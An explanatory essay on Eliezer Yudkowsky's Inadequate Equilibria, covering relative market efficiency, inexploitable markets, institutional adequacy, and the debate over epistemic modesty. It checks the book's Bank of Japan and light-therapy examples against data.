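# "Efficient relative to you": Eliezer Yudkowsky on when an outsider can know better than markets and experts

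## What it means for a market to be efficient relative to you

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book about when you should expect to do something unusually well. For example, a patient may wonder whether a treatment her doctor never mentioned could work, and a would-be founder may wonder whether a good business idea is still available. Each has to judge how likely it is that other people, many of them better qualified, have overlooked something. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, starts with financial markets, where economists already have a theory of when one observer can expect to know better than many competitors. He then applies the theory to institutions that don't set prices.

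### Prices and the people who compete over them

A market price is the price at which the amount people want to buy equals the amount other people want to sell. It implies nothing about what a thing ought to cost. A trader who expects a share to rise can buy it, and one who expects it to fall can short-sell it. To short-sell, the trader borrows the share and sells it today for, say, $40. If the price later falls to $30, the trader buys the share back, returns it to the lender and keeps the $10 difference, less the cost of borrowing. Buying pushes the price up and short-selling pushes it down, so a trader who makes money from a pricing error also reduces the error.

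The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that, because of this competition, prices already reflect the available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains how this happens. When traders see a sign of high future value that isn't reflected in the price, they buy, which bids the price up until it fully reflects what they saw.

Economists like to introduce market efficiency with a joke, which Yudkowsky repeats. Two economists are walking when one notices a $20 bill on the ground. The other says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. On a quiet street, this reasoning is silly. When Yudkowsky asked twenty young people whether they had ever found a $20 bill on the street, five said they had. But suppose you think you see a $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central, a busy New York train station.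 Thousands of people who like money have walked past it, so it is probably fake or glued down, and you are more likely to be mistaken than they are.

Yudkowsky reserves the Grand Central attitude for a fairly narrow class of prices, the short-term prices of heavily traded shares relative to one another. Firms hire physics PhDs to work on these prices, buy them enormous computing clusters and pay them by results, which arrive quickly. Thousands of separate actors can trade on an error without anybody's permission, and one who finds a 1% systematic mistake can make a billion dollars while correcting it. He leaves open whether stocks in general are priced sensibly relative to bonds.

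### The definition

A market, institution or agent is efficient relative to you if you cannot predict its average error from what you know and can work out. Write P for its present estimate (for a market, the price), V for the value that later comes to light, and K for everything you know and can compute. Then the condition is

E[V − P | K] = 0

where E stands for expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by how probable you think each one is.

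Yudkowsky explains the condition with an example from outside markets. Suppose you ask a superintelligent AI system how many hydrogen atoms there are in the Sun. You don't expect an answer correct to the last atom, since no instrument could weigh the Sun that precisely. But it would be odd to predict that the answer will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light and the system may have forgotten this. The system can think of any reason for an underestimate that you can, and correct for it. You expect some error, perhaps a large one, but your best guess is that overestimates and underestimates would average out to zero.

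The price is among the things you know. If your expected value for V − P is zero once you have taken P into account, then your best estimate of V is P. Suppose you thought a share was worth $45 before you saw that its price was $37.70. If the market is efficient relative to you, you should now think the share is worth $37.70. Calling a market efficient relative to you therefore commits you to adopting its prices as your own estimates. Yudkowsky does this for large stocks, and he regards any impulse to second-guess the market's estimates as a mistake on his part.

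None of this requires prices to hold still, or likely moves to balance. In the book's worked case, a stock has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The expected change is

0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 + 0.5 × $0 = $3 − $3 = $0.

Suppose a stock rises three times in five, but its falls are larger, so its average change is zero. If you bet on "up" every time, you would usually be right and still make nothing on average. People often shorten the definition to "you cannot predict the direction of its errors", which is imprecise because you can predict the more likely direction here. In *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Yudkowsky writes of being unable to predict "directional biases". That is correct if "bias" has its statistical meaning of average error, but not if it means the more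 likely direction.

Investors want to be paid for waiting and for bearing risk. As Econlib's account of the theory points out, a share's price should therefore rise on average even in a perfectly efficient market. If investors require a return r, the condition becomes E[V | K] = (1 + r)P. With a required return of 7%, a $100 share should be worth $107 in a year on average, so beating the market means predicting an average return above 7%.

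Nobody can look up r. In *My Life in Finance*, Eugene Fama, the economist who coined the term "efficient markets", calls this the joint hypothesis problem. Any test of efficiency also tests a theory about the returns investors require, so when the test fails, the market may be inefficient or the theory may be wrong. Anyone judging their own record has the same problem. A trader who earns 12% a year may have found a pricing error, or may be earning the normal return for a risk that has not yet led to a loss. Arbital gives the example of someone who makes steady money selling options by a simple method. The sensible guess is that the options will one day lose enough to wipe out all the gains.

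### Efficient with respect to what?

Long before Yudkowsky, economists defined efficiency relative to a body of information. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if prices "fully reflect" available information, but noted that this phrase is too general to test. He therefore specified the information. Let Φ be some set of facts available today. In an efficient market, the gap between tomorrow's price and the price one would project from Φ has an expected value of zero, given Φ. Fama called this a "fair game", meaning that no trading rule that uses only Φ can have an expected profit above the normal return.

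The strength of the hypothesis depends on what Φ includes. In the weak form, Φ includes only past prices. In the semi-strong form, it includes all public information, such as earnings reports and stock splits. Researchers test the strong form by checking whether some groups have private access to information that the price does not yet reflect. Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form. He granted that the full hypothesis is an extreme that nobody should expect to be literally true.

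Later definitions referred to traders' profits. Michael Jensen (1978) held that a market is efficient with respect to a set of information if nobody can make economic profits, meaning profits after all costs, by trading on it. Burton Malkiel (1992), whose definition Franzoni (2026) quotes in lecture slides on finance, also asked whether prices would move if the information were revealed to everyone. A definition has to allow for costs because, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980, if prices reflected all information, nobody would earn anything by gathering it, and so nobody would gather it. Yudkowsky similarly expects a liquid market to be just exploitable enough to pay competent professionals what they could earn elsewhere.

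An information set doesn't capture how well someone can use the information, however. Two people can read the same price history and only one of them find anything useful in it. Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, gives the example of the Medallion Fund, started by the investor Jim Simons, which returned an average of 39.9% a year after fees from 1989 to 2022. Other investors had access to much the same market data.

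Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, proposed calling a market efficient only with respect to given resources, such as time or memory. It is efficient in this sense if no strategy that uses only those resources can make a profit. A market can then be efficient for a day-trader and inefficient for a hedge fund with better computers. The paper also proves that a little more memory can make this difference. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the market goes up or down by 1 on Monday, and another decides Tuesday's move. On Wednesday the market goes up if the two earlier moves matched and down if they differed, and then the cycle repeats with new flips. To a trader who remembers only the previous day, every move looks like a coin flip, so none of her strategies has a positive expected gain. A trader who remembers two days can predict every Wednesday's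 move. For any length of memory, there is a similar market in which traders with that much memory can't expect to profit but a trader who remembers one more day can.

They also show that the weaker traders create some of the opportunity. When a short-memory trader acts on the patterns she can see, her trades can distort the market and give a long-memory trader a larger profit than was available before she arrived.

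In *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, Maymin (2010) asks how much computing it would take to find every pattern. On each of n past days, a strategy could have bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stayed out, so there are 3 to the power n possible records. Checking whether one strategy made money takes a single pass through the data, but searching them all takes time that grows exponentially with n. Computer scientists don't know whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, a question they call P versus NP. Maymin argues that even weak-form efficiency holds only if the answer is yes. Most finance professors believe in weak-form efficiency and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, so if Maymin is right, one of these majorities is mistaken.

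Weinberger objects that Maymin's model omits the order book, the exchange's list of current offers to buy and sell. He also objects that it considers only when to enter a trade, although a trader realizes a profit only on exiting. Weinberger proves that, with the order book included, using all the market information is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be even harder. He concludes, nearly opposite to Maymin, that the market looks efficient to participants in practice because they cannot do the computation. He would define a market as efficient to a given participant if none of the information available to them is useful to them.

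I find no conflict here for an ordinary investor.

 

Patterns too hard for all the professionals together will be too hard for her as well, so a market could fail Maymin's test and still be efficient relative to her. Weinberger saw a small example at the bank HSBC. When he joined in 1992, one trader there worked full-time finding currencies that yielded more when exchanged through a third currency than directly. Within months the bank had to reassign the trader because its systems had become too slow to catch the gaps regularly. Very fast systems still catch them sometimes.

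### From a trader's resources to a whole observer

Yudkowsky writes that he doubts any of his basic ideas are new to economics, and his definition clearly resembles the earlier ones. The difference is in K. Fama used a list of facts, and Hasanhodzic and colleagues used a memory limit, while Yudkowsky uses the observer's whole ability: facts, computing power, training, judgement, and any clever argument the observer might think of. In the book's one-line version, reproduced in Quotables' *What capitalism is good at* (2018), Microsoft's share price is neither too low nor too high relative to anything you can possibly know. He suggests that "relative efficiency" might be a better name. Today's stock markets are efficient relative to you, to Yudkowsky, and to an uncle who thinks skill tripled his money last year. They may not be efficient relative to the best hedge fund managers or to company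 insiders with a secret, and they would not be efficient relative to a superintelligence.

The change makes efficiency harder to test. An economist can list past prices and test whether they predict returns, but nobody can list everything a person knows and could work out. So although the formula is exact, applying it takes judgement, mostly about who else is competing and what they stand to gain. The definition also no longer needs a price. It applies to anything that produces estimates, which is why it can cover the hydrogen example.

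### Inefficient but inexploitable

In a market where anyone can buy or short-sell freely, knowing better than the price is the same as being able to profit from it. Yudkowsky calls a market inexploitable if you can't find a strategy that knowably gets you much more of some resource, such as money, than other competitors get. Where people can't trade this freely, a market can be inexploitable even though its prices are predictably wrong.

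Yudkowsky gives the example of an imaginary town called Boomville, which has 100,000 houses, about 10,000 of which come up for sale each year. Twenty thousand optimists believe that prices there can only go up. Ten thousand hedge fund managers think, correctly in this example, that the local shale-oil business may collapse and bring down house prices.

The optimists bid against one another for the 10,000 houses, and the price climbs until half the optimists give up. The managers decline to buy, which lowers demand a little, but there are still two optimists for every house. To bring the price down, the managers would have to supply the disappointed optimists with a substitute as good as a Boomville house. They can't, because nobody can borrow the house at 6702 West Street, sell it, and later return an identical one. A manager could short the shares of home builders or property trusts, but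 that is a bet on housing in general and adds no houses to Boomville. So the price stays too high, and the informed people who know this can't profit from it.

Now suppose a house goes on sale for much less than it will predictably fetch later. Any one of many rational investors can correct this error by buying the house. Overpricing can't be corrected this way, so it lasts, and a frothy housing market will have many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones. A careless buyer can easily lose money in such a market, but even a clever one will struggle to make any. An ordinary family may therefore do well to judge for themselves whether a house is worth its price, though doing the same for a large company's shares would be a waste of effort.

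Edward Miller made the point about short sales in 1977, arguing that when investors disagree and the pessimists cannot sell short, the optimists set the price. Yudkowsky learned of it through the economist Robert Shiller. It also applies to parts of the stock market, since some shares are hard to borrow and therefore hard to short. Yudkowsky cites a finding by Drechsler and Drechsler that a broad fund holding only easily shorted stocks would have returned 5% more than ordinary index funds in recent years.

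Startups are another market without short sales. The photo-sharing company Color Labs raised $41 million, nearly half of it from the well-known investment firm Sequoia Capital, while commenters on the forum Hacker News predicted failure. The company later sold itself to Apple for $7 million. One failure is weak evidence that the commenters had insight, since many startups fail and people remember the predictions that came true. But even if the commenters knew better than Sequoia, they had no way to bet against the company.

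Whether a market is exploitable depends on who you are, just as its efficiency does. Someone who already owns a house in Boomville can profit from the high price by selling. Scattered Thoughts, a reader's notes on the book, also defines "exploitable" relative to an observer.

Yudkowsky borrows the physics term "free energy", the part of a system's energy that can do work, to describe what efficient and merely inexploitable markets have in common. He uses it to mean gains still open to anyone who competes for them. Competitors take such gains wherever they find them, so none are left at equilibrium. In a liquid stock market every predictable price change is free energy, so at equilibrium no price changes are predictable. In Boomville the coming fall in prices is predictable, but outsiders can't profit from it, so it can remain predictable at equilibrium. The idea also applies where people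 compete for publications or prestige. There Yudkowsky also asks whether a system is adequate, meaning that the obvious opportunities to turn, say, dollars into lives saved are already taken.

Fees and rules can keep traders from correcting a wrong price, just as a ban on short sales can. At one point in the 2016 American presidential election, traders on PredictIt, a prediction market open to Americans, put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60%, while traders on Betfair, a larger international market, put it at 80%. A contract on these markets pays a dollar if its candidate wins. In principle, someone could buy Clinton for 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump for 20 cents on Betfair, then collect a dollar if either won, a nearly riskless return of 25% on the 80 cents spent.

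PredictIt, however, charged 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. If Clinton won, the first fee would take 4 cents of the 40-cent profit, and withdrawing the remaining 96 cents would cost almost 5 more, so the 20-cent margin would shrink to about 11. Yudkowsky also faced income taxes of 28% and 9.3%. If these applied to the PredictIt gain with no deduction for the losing stake on Betfair, they would take all of the remaining 11 cents. PredictIt also capped each position at $850, and American law restricted betting on foreign markets. Yudkowsky estimated that his expected gain from buying Clinton shares on PredictIt alone would be not much more than $30, for a fair amount of time and trouble.

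Without the fees, limits and taxes, other traders would have bought Clinton on PredictIt and Trump on Betfair until the two prices agreed, leaving no gap for Yudkowsky to notice. As a test of whether a reader has absorbed the idea, he offers the tempting complaint that only the silly rules stood between him and free money.

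## Yudkowsky's case that outsiders can sometimes see what institutions miss

A patient choosing a treatment wants to know whether medicine has overlooked something that would help her. She isn't competing with anyone for a profit, so she can't learn this from whether a market is efficient. Yudkowsky uses the concept of adequacy for questions like hers.

### Adequacy and its two units

Inexploitability concerns a single resource, such as dollars, while adequacy concerns the rate at which a system turns one thing into another, such as lives saved per dollar. A health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken every obvious opportunity to save lives for $10 each. The same system is inadequate at $1,000 per life if it has missed an obvious way to save lives at that price. Yudkowsky calls judging where a society is likely to have missed such opportunities, based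 on incentives and observation, "inadequacy analysis".

His main model of how a gap arises has two groups, academics and grantmakers, and a research project needs one of each. Academics want citations. Suppose that someone in the field is almost certain to take up any clearly visible project that promises at least 2 citations per day of work, say 80 citations for 40 days, because an average paper does far worse, with perhaps 10 citations for a year's work.

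In the first version of the model, the grantmakers are benevolent. They want quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a measure that counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less, and they will fund anything that clearly yields one QALY per $100. If a project would yield 1,000 QALYs per dollar but hardly any citations, the grantmakers would fund it, but no academic would want to do it.

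One altruistic researcher who cares more about QALYs than citations can fix this by proposing the project, which the grantmakers will gladly fund. A second altruist can then take the next most neglected project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, so the field improves with each altruist who joins.

In the second version the grantmakers want prestige. Yudkowsky measures it in microHawkings, millionths of the prestige that comes from an association with the physicist Stephen Hawking. If some grantmaker will jump at 20 microHawkings per dollar, a whole Hawking is worth $50,000. Write c for a project's citations per workday and h for its microHawkings per dollar. At equilibrium the field carries out the projects for which

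c ≥ 2 and h ≥ 20.

The condition doesn't include QALYs. Everyone in the field could be working as hard as they can for citations or prestige while a project that would yield 100 QALYs per dollar, ten thousand times the rate that satisfied the benevolent grantmakers, goes unfunded because it brings neither. The project needs both an altruistic grantmaker and a qualified, altruistic researcher. They have to find each other, but academia matches researchers to funders far less efficiently than a stock exchange matches buyers to sellers.

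The model explains how a large gap could last, but it doesn't establish that real grantmakers behave this way. Yudkowsky takes that premise from an argument by the economist Robin Hanson for the sake of the example. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who admired the book, doubts that most failures need such a complicated explanation. He writes in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that when he looked for the cause of his own problems with bureaucracies, about two-thirds of the time he found a single person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. If he is right, replacing one official will often do more than changing incentives.

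### The Free Energy Fallacy

People who see a system doing its job badly often conclude that they could win by doing it well. Yudkowsky calls this the Free Energy Fallacy, and his example is a good cook who expects to take over a system that is supposed to cook omelettes and cooks terrible ones. But the researchers in this system already spend every working hour trying to get into prestigious journals. The journals have more submissions than space, and screen them by the author's institution or by how technically difficult the paper looks. The grantmakers have thousands of applicants and would endanger their careers by backing the wrong one. Better omelettes might help someone already competitive in all these other ways, but the newcomer isn't.

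The same goes for business. Yudkowsky reckons that even when you know a better way of doing something than existing companies do, 99 times out of 100 you can't make money from it. Similarly, a charity founder may well do more good per dollar than other charities, but she still has to compete with all of them for donations.

### The Bank of Japan

The book opens with a case in which Yudkowsky thought he knew better than a central bank but couldn't profit from it. In early 2013 he was drafting a paper that needed a growth rate for a fully developed country. A footnote excluded Japan because he considered its monetary policy deranged. He believed the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. A shortage of money can leave workers and factories idle, because when spending falls and employers can't easily cut wages, they cut jobs instead. He thought trillions of dollars of real growth were at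 stake.

A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, since Japan also had an ageing population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation, any of which might explain a slump. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't worked out the diagnosis himself. He had read economists' blogs, notably Scott Sumner's, had seen some of them make correct predictions, and found the arguments sound as far as he could follow them. Ben Bernanke and several Nobel laureates had also criticised the Bank, so someone who deferred to the right experts could have reached the same view.

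Such a mistake could survive because nobody who understood it stood to gain by correcting it. Investors had already marked down Japanese shares to allow for the bad policy, so Yudkowsky couldn't profit by selling them short. No trade could change the policy either, since only the Bank controls Japan's money supply. Its governors could change it, but none of them would receive a million-dollar bonus for adding a trillion dollars to the economy. Politicians had pressed the Bank to act, and it had refused. Yudkowsky grants that governors with these incentives might still have been competent, but he denies that anyone should have assumed they were. He could therefore believe the bloggers on fairly ordinary evidence.

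Less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank changed its policy. Shinzo Abe, the new prime minister, had campaigned on monetary policy. Under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank set out to double the money supply by buying bonds with newly created money. Share prices rose sharply as soon as investors learned of the plan. Immediately afterwards, according to the book, Japan's real GDP (its output adjusted for inflation) grew by 2.3%, having previously trended downward.

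Official data don't support this. *Quarterly Estimates of GDP* (2014), from Japan's Cabinet Office, put growth at 4.7% in 2010, −0.5% in 2011, 1.4% in 2012 and 1.5% in 2013. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, used later official figures, which put 2013 growth at about 2.0%. He found no falling trend before Kuroda took office, apart from the global recession, and no clear change of trend afterward.

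The 2.3% may refer to the fiscal year that ended in March 2014, for which Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting (2014) forecast growth of 2.2%. Households were then buying ahead of a rise in the consumption tax. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 6.8% in the quarter after the tax rose, according to the Cabinet Office's *Gross Domestic Product* (2014).

It is also hard to know how much Kuroda's easing contributed to growth in 2013. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.5% in the first quarter, before the easing began in April, and at 4.1%, 0.9% and 0.7% in the next three. Abe's election may have raised growth early in the year by leading people to expect easy money. But public investment rose 11.4% that year, and in the Cabinet Office's breakdown public demand added 0.9 percentage points to growth, as much as private demand.

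The Bank of Japan repeatedly missed its 2% inflation target. In October 2015 its board delayed the date for reaching it by about half a year, and in December some members opposed extra measures meant to sustain the Bank's monetary easing. One of them, Koji Ishida, argued that a central bank could not take such steps, according to Adnkronos' *BOJ Bulldozes Massive Easing despite Little Yield in Late 2015* (2026).

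The Bank ended the programme in March 2024 and published a review of it that December. It concluded that the easing had shifted inflation expectations somewhat, but too little to anchor inflation at 2% (Kihara and Yamazaki, 2024, *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*). Kihara also reports the Bank's estimate that the easing raised the level of GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average. Japan's economy was worth roughly $5 trillion a year in 2013, so the gain was about $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or $0.7 trillion to $1 trillion over the programme's eleven years.

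That is a large sum, though less than "trillions", and it is the Bank's estimate of its own work. Bloomberg's *Japan stimulus staved off years of deflation BOJ study says* (2024) notes that the Bank's studies generally favour its past conduct. Academic estimates vary widely. In *Survey of the Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy*, Aoki and Ueda (2025) reviewed studies of bond purchases large enough to raise banks' reserves by 10%. The estimated effect on output ranged from statistically insignificant to about 3%, and they caution that economists still struggle to isolate the effects of monetary policy.

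The employment data support Yudkowsky better. Koichi Hamada, an economist who advised Abe, argues in *Japan's Giant of Central Banking* (Project Syndicate) that people who criticise the policy for missing its inflation target ignore a dramatic strengthening of the labour market. Sumner also points to unemployment well below its level in the 2006 boom, and to the jump in share prices. He thinks Kuroda's policy raised real GDP for a time but calls the figure of trillions excessive.

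Yudkowsky could reply that the Bank still created too little money, since inflation stayed low. If that is right, Japan never properly tried the policy he favoured, and he can't count 2013 as its success.

A commenter on the first chapter questioned whether Japan had been doing so badly. From 1992 to 2007 its GDP per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, against 2.0% in the United States, and its unemployment rate never passed 5.6%. Japan looks much worse when measured by total GDP, which was 73% of America's in 1995 and is 14% today, according to a January 2025 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, but exchange rates and population growth account for part of that fall.

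The commenter's figures make the Bank's error look much less glaring, but it could still have been costly. A gap of 0.6 points a year compounds to about 9% over fifteen years, and in an economy of Japan's size the missing output adds up to trillions of dollars. These figures don't show how much of the gap better monetary policy would have closed.

Yudkowsky was probably right that the Bank of Japan was too cautious, but he overstated the evidence that its caution had cost Japan trillions, and he misread the data he thought had proved his point. The misreading is awkward because the book offers Japan as an example of what a careful amateur can judge.

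### More light

Yudkowsky's other main example is the treatment of his wife Brienne's severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. By 2014 she had tried sitting in front of a small lightbox for an hour a day, which hadn't worked, and staying in sunny Chile, which had. So Yudkowsky thought the obvious next step was to fill the house with light.

He searched online and found no sign that anyone had tried this. By his rough figures, 7% of people have the severe form and lightboxes help about half of them, so a treatment for the rest could benefit some nine million Americans, and a company could make money selling it. Yudkowsky didn't trust medical research to be so thorough that any good treatment would already be on sale, and a trial at home would cost only about $600.

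Yudkowsky put up 130 LED bulbs, each as bright as a 60-watt incandescent bulb, half in the living room and half in the bedroom, where some came on at 7:30 in the morning. Brienne's symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015. They partly returned the next winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. He also tested the lighting market. He had suspected that American bulbs were overpriced, so he first ordered cheap ones from Hong Kong, but they were dim and poorly coloured.

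Brienne's recovery is weak evidence because she was only one patient and knew what treatment she was getting. *BioClock* (2025), the protocol for a new trial of light therapy, describes an earlier trial with 96 patients. After three weeks, 61% of those who sat in bright light for an hour and a half a day had recovered, but so had 32% of those who sat in dim light. Brienne had already failed to respond to a lightbox, so expectation is a less likely explanation for her recovery. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, though he expected it to work often enough to be worth trying in severe, resistant cases.

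Sandkühler and colleagues have since run a randomised trial, which they say was inspired by the online communities around Yudkowsky's writing. They used about 100,000 lumens, roughly the output of his 130 bulbs. According to *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment* (2024), a review of depression treatments, 62 participants spent either six hours a day in a very bright room at home or 30 minutes a day at a standard 10,000-lux lightbox (lux measures the light that falls on a surface). Symptoms improved similarly in both groups.

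So whole-room light looks like a reasonable alternative to the box. There is no sign yet that it works better for the average patient, but a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. We also can't tell from the averages whether the bright room helps people like Brienne, for whom the box didn't work. Brightness may not be the main factor. Meesters, Dekker and colleagues (2011), in *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light*, found that bluish light of only 750 lux worked as well as standard light of 10,000 lux.

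Medicine seems to have missed less here than Yudkowsky supposed. The 2024 review also describes an earlier study in which 50 patients spent up to two hours each weekday in a light therapy room, so the idea of lighting a whole room predates the home trial. But nobody seems to have tested bright light at home for most of the day until his readers took an interest. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025) are now following this up with a plan, set out in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, to light a room with parallel beams that resemble sunlight.

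### How much a reader may hope for

Yudkowsky criticised the Bank of Japan by choosing between economists who already disagreed, not by inventing his own economic theory. He compares this to picking the likely winner among four runners in a fifty-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning the race yourself. He bases his expectations for his readers on that difference.

Yudkowsky suggests that a reader may substantially improve on what civilisation knows about something at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work. He says a few people manage it up to ten times, and that anyone who claims more is a crackpot. About once a year, a reader may combine sound but neglected ideas into something that beats the best available option for personal use, after a few weeks of research and a good deal of testing. Examples are the light bulbs and a meal-replacement drink he designed in 2014, though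 the drink failed to keep his weight down. A reader can far more often pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts, provided she can follow the arguments and has good signs of whom to trust.

He offers these numbers from experience, without data. His Japan example also shows how even choosing which economist to trust can go wrong. Sumner's proposals are about nominal GDP, which isn't adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky looked for confirmation in real GDP, which was the wrong measure to check even if he had chosen the right economist.

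He also warns that anyone who looks for inadequacy will find it everywhere, even where it doesn't exist, because every institution has some bad incentives. His remedy is to ask what else would be true if the accusation were correct. For years, American hospitals fed some newborns intravenously with a formula that damaged their livers, although a safer one, Omegaven, existed. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven from Boston Children's Hospital, which is hard to reconcile with the cynical explanation that parents don't really care about babies so young.

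Yudkowsky also advises betting real money. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of the masses it might have had. Reading attacks on string theory had lowered his opinion of theoretical physics. The physicists found the particle in the remaining 10%, and he made no more bets of that kind.

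## The case for deferring to experts, and the replies

Yudkowsky's method relies on readers to judge for themselves which institutions have bad incentives, which dissenting expert to believe, and whether they have really understood that expert's argument. Some of his friends doubt that people can do this reliably. He calls their position "modest epistemology", a term he applies to any view that you should distrust your own reasoning when it disagrees with the majority or the experts.

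The software developer Hal Finney, whom Yudkowsky quotes, made an early version of the case for deference. Finney thought the average person would hold more accurate opinions by adopting the most popular position on as many issues as possible. He therefore made the majority view his default and required a better reason for leaving it than that his own opinion seemed sound to him.

### One vote each

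Gregory Lewis, who works on catastrophic biological risks, makes a stronger and more careful case in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He starts from the idea of an epistemic peer, someone as well informed as you and as good at judging the question. He holds that you should give your own conviction no more weight than a peer's, and less weight than that of someone who is a better judge than you.

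In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they share all their reasons, Adam still thinks the probability is 0.8 and Beatrice thinks it is 0.4. Oliver knows only that the two are equally good judges, so he has no reason to favour either and settles on 0.6. If they argued about ten thousand trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by always leaning towards Adam. Adam and Beatrice know as much about each other's reliability as Oliver does, so Lewis concludes that they should both move to 0.6.

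Adam may feel that he is ignoring what he knows about the leaves. Lewis answers that Adam's 0.8 already takes the leaves into account. If Adam moved to 0.6 and then went back up a little because the leaves look like oak, he would count them twice.

The benefit of averaging guesses grows with the number of people. Suppose n people guess how many sweets are in a jar, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of s. The average of their guesses then has a typical error of s/√n, which is about a third of one person's error with ten people and a tenth with a hundred.

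Lewis grants that plain averaging isn't always right, and cites a puzzle of Finney's. Someone flips two coins out of sight. You learn that the first is heads, another person learns that the second is heads, and each of you reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. Averaging gives 1/2, but if either of you had learned that your coin was tails, you would have reported zero, so after hearing each other you should both be certain of two heads. Lewis expects a better rule to give roughly the same results as averaging in ordinary disagreements.

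The puzzle also illustrates a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns two ideally rational people who started with the same probabilities and have since seen different evidence. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two estimates must be equal, because each person's estimate is evidence about what that person has seen. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to less ideal reasoners. When two people with the same starting point remain in open disagreement, at least one of them is making a mistake, though the theorem doesn't show which one, or that the truth lies halfway between them.

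### "How are you better?"

People who want to set the experts aside usually start by finding fault with them. Lewis asks such people, "How are you better?" If economists have a poor record of prediction, that counts in your favour only if your record is better, and they still know more economics than you do. If ideology biases them, it probably biases you too. Drug companies want favourable trial results, but these are easier to get if the drug works, so even their research is some evidence. And even if you disqualified every professional philosopher on consciousness, you would still have to consider thoughtful people outside universities, who may not agree with you either.

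He is equally wary of simple arguments that seem to settle a question. When pollsters asked 38 leading American economists whether a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, their answers were fairly evenly divided. An introductory economics course can leave a student certain that a minimum wage destroys jobs, but these economists all know the introductory argument, so she should suspect that they also know something she doesn't.

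Lewis suggests that outsiders with an argument the experts haven't heard show it to them and see whether they change their minds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's first chapter recalls that the philosopher David Chalmers once sent Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory to half a dozen leading decision theorists, and that none was impressed. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one of Yudkowsky's defenders answers that new ideas can take decades to spread through a field. That is true, but people with bad ideas can say it too. The specialists' reaction should make an outsider less confident in the theory, though it doesn't refute it.

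### Rule M

Yudkowsky replies that a good reasoner uses all the evidence, including evidence about her own methods. If she has learned how to revise probabilities correctly, studied the common biases and practised avoiding them, she should estimate the accuracy of someone who has done those things. If she estimated only the accuracy of people who think they reason well, she would ignore most of what she knows about herself.

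Defenders of modesty object that a crackpot could say the same about his own methods. Yudkowsky answers that it is a mistake to design advice around crackpots, because they can misuse any advice. He then tries to state the principle behind the objection, which he calls Rule M, for modesty. Take a broad class of beliefs, such as "my way of reasoning is better than average", which some people hold because they trust the Bible and others because they use probability theory. Suppose people who hold such beliefs are wrong at some average rate F, and most of them think they are exceptions. Under Rule M, you must take F as your own error rate and may not consider which kind of believer you are.

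To show that Rule M can't be right, Yudkowsky applies it to dreaming. Many dreamers believe they are awake. Under the rule, you can't appeal to how clear and detailed your experience is, because a dreamer might make the same claim. You may consider only the whole class of people who think they are awake. If people spend a third of their time asleep, the rule implies that you should be only about 67% sure you are awake.

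Even under the rule, 67% is too low, because it is calculated by counting all sleep as dreaming. With two hours of dreams and sixteen waking hours a day, the answer would be 16/18, or 89%, which is still absurdly low for someone reading at a desk. A waking person still has evidence that she is awake, even if a dreamer may be unable to tell that she is dreaming.

Rule M fairly describes one argument Yudkowsky had heard. An acquaintance said that brains are like receivers handed out at random, so nobody may assume theirs is better than average. When Yudkowsky asked him why he didn't then believe in God, as most people do, the man replied, "Just no."

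Lewis's view largely avoids these objections. He tells you to weigh people by their knowledge, skill and record, and to correct for any bias you know a group to have. He also sees no need to defer on questions where you have no peers, such as the colour of your own desk, and whether you are awake is surely another. He puts the probability that God exists at about 0.1. He gives little weight to the number of believers because they didn't reach their belief independently, and he notes that better-informed people tend to be atheists. Rule M would not let him adjust for either independence or knowledge.

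But you need your own judgement to make such adjustments. Lewis discusses someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, would have said yes. You have to know something about the physics to tell that the physicists are the right experts. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that you often can't tell who counts as a peer without looking into the disputed arguments.

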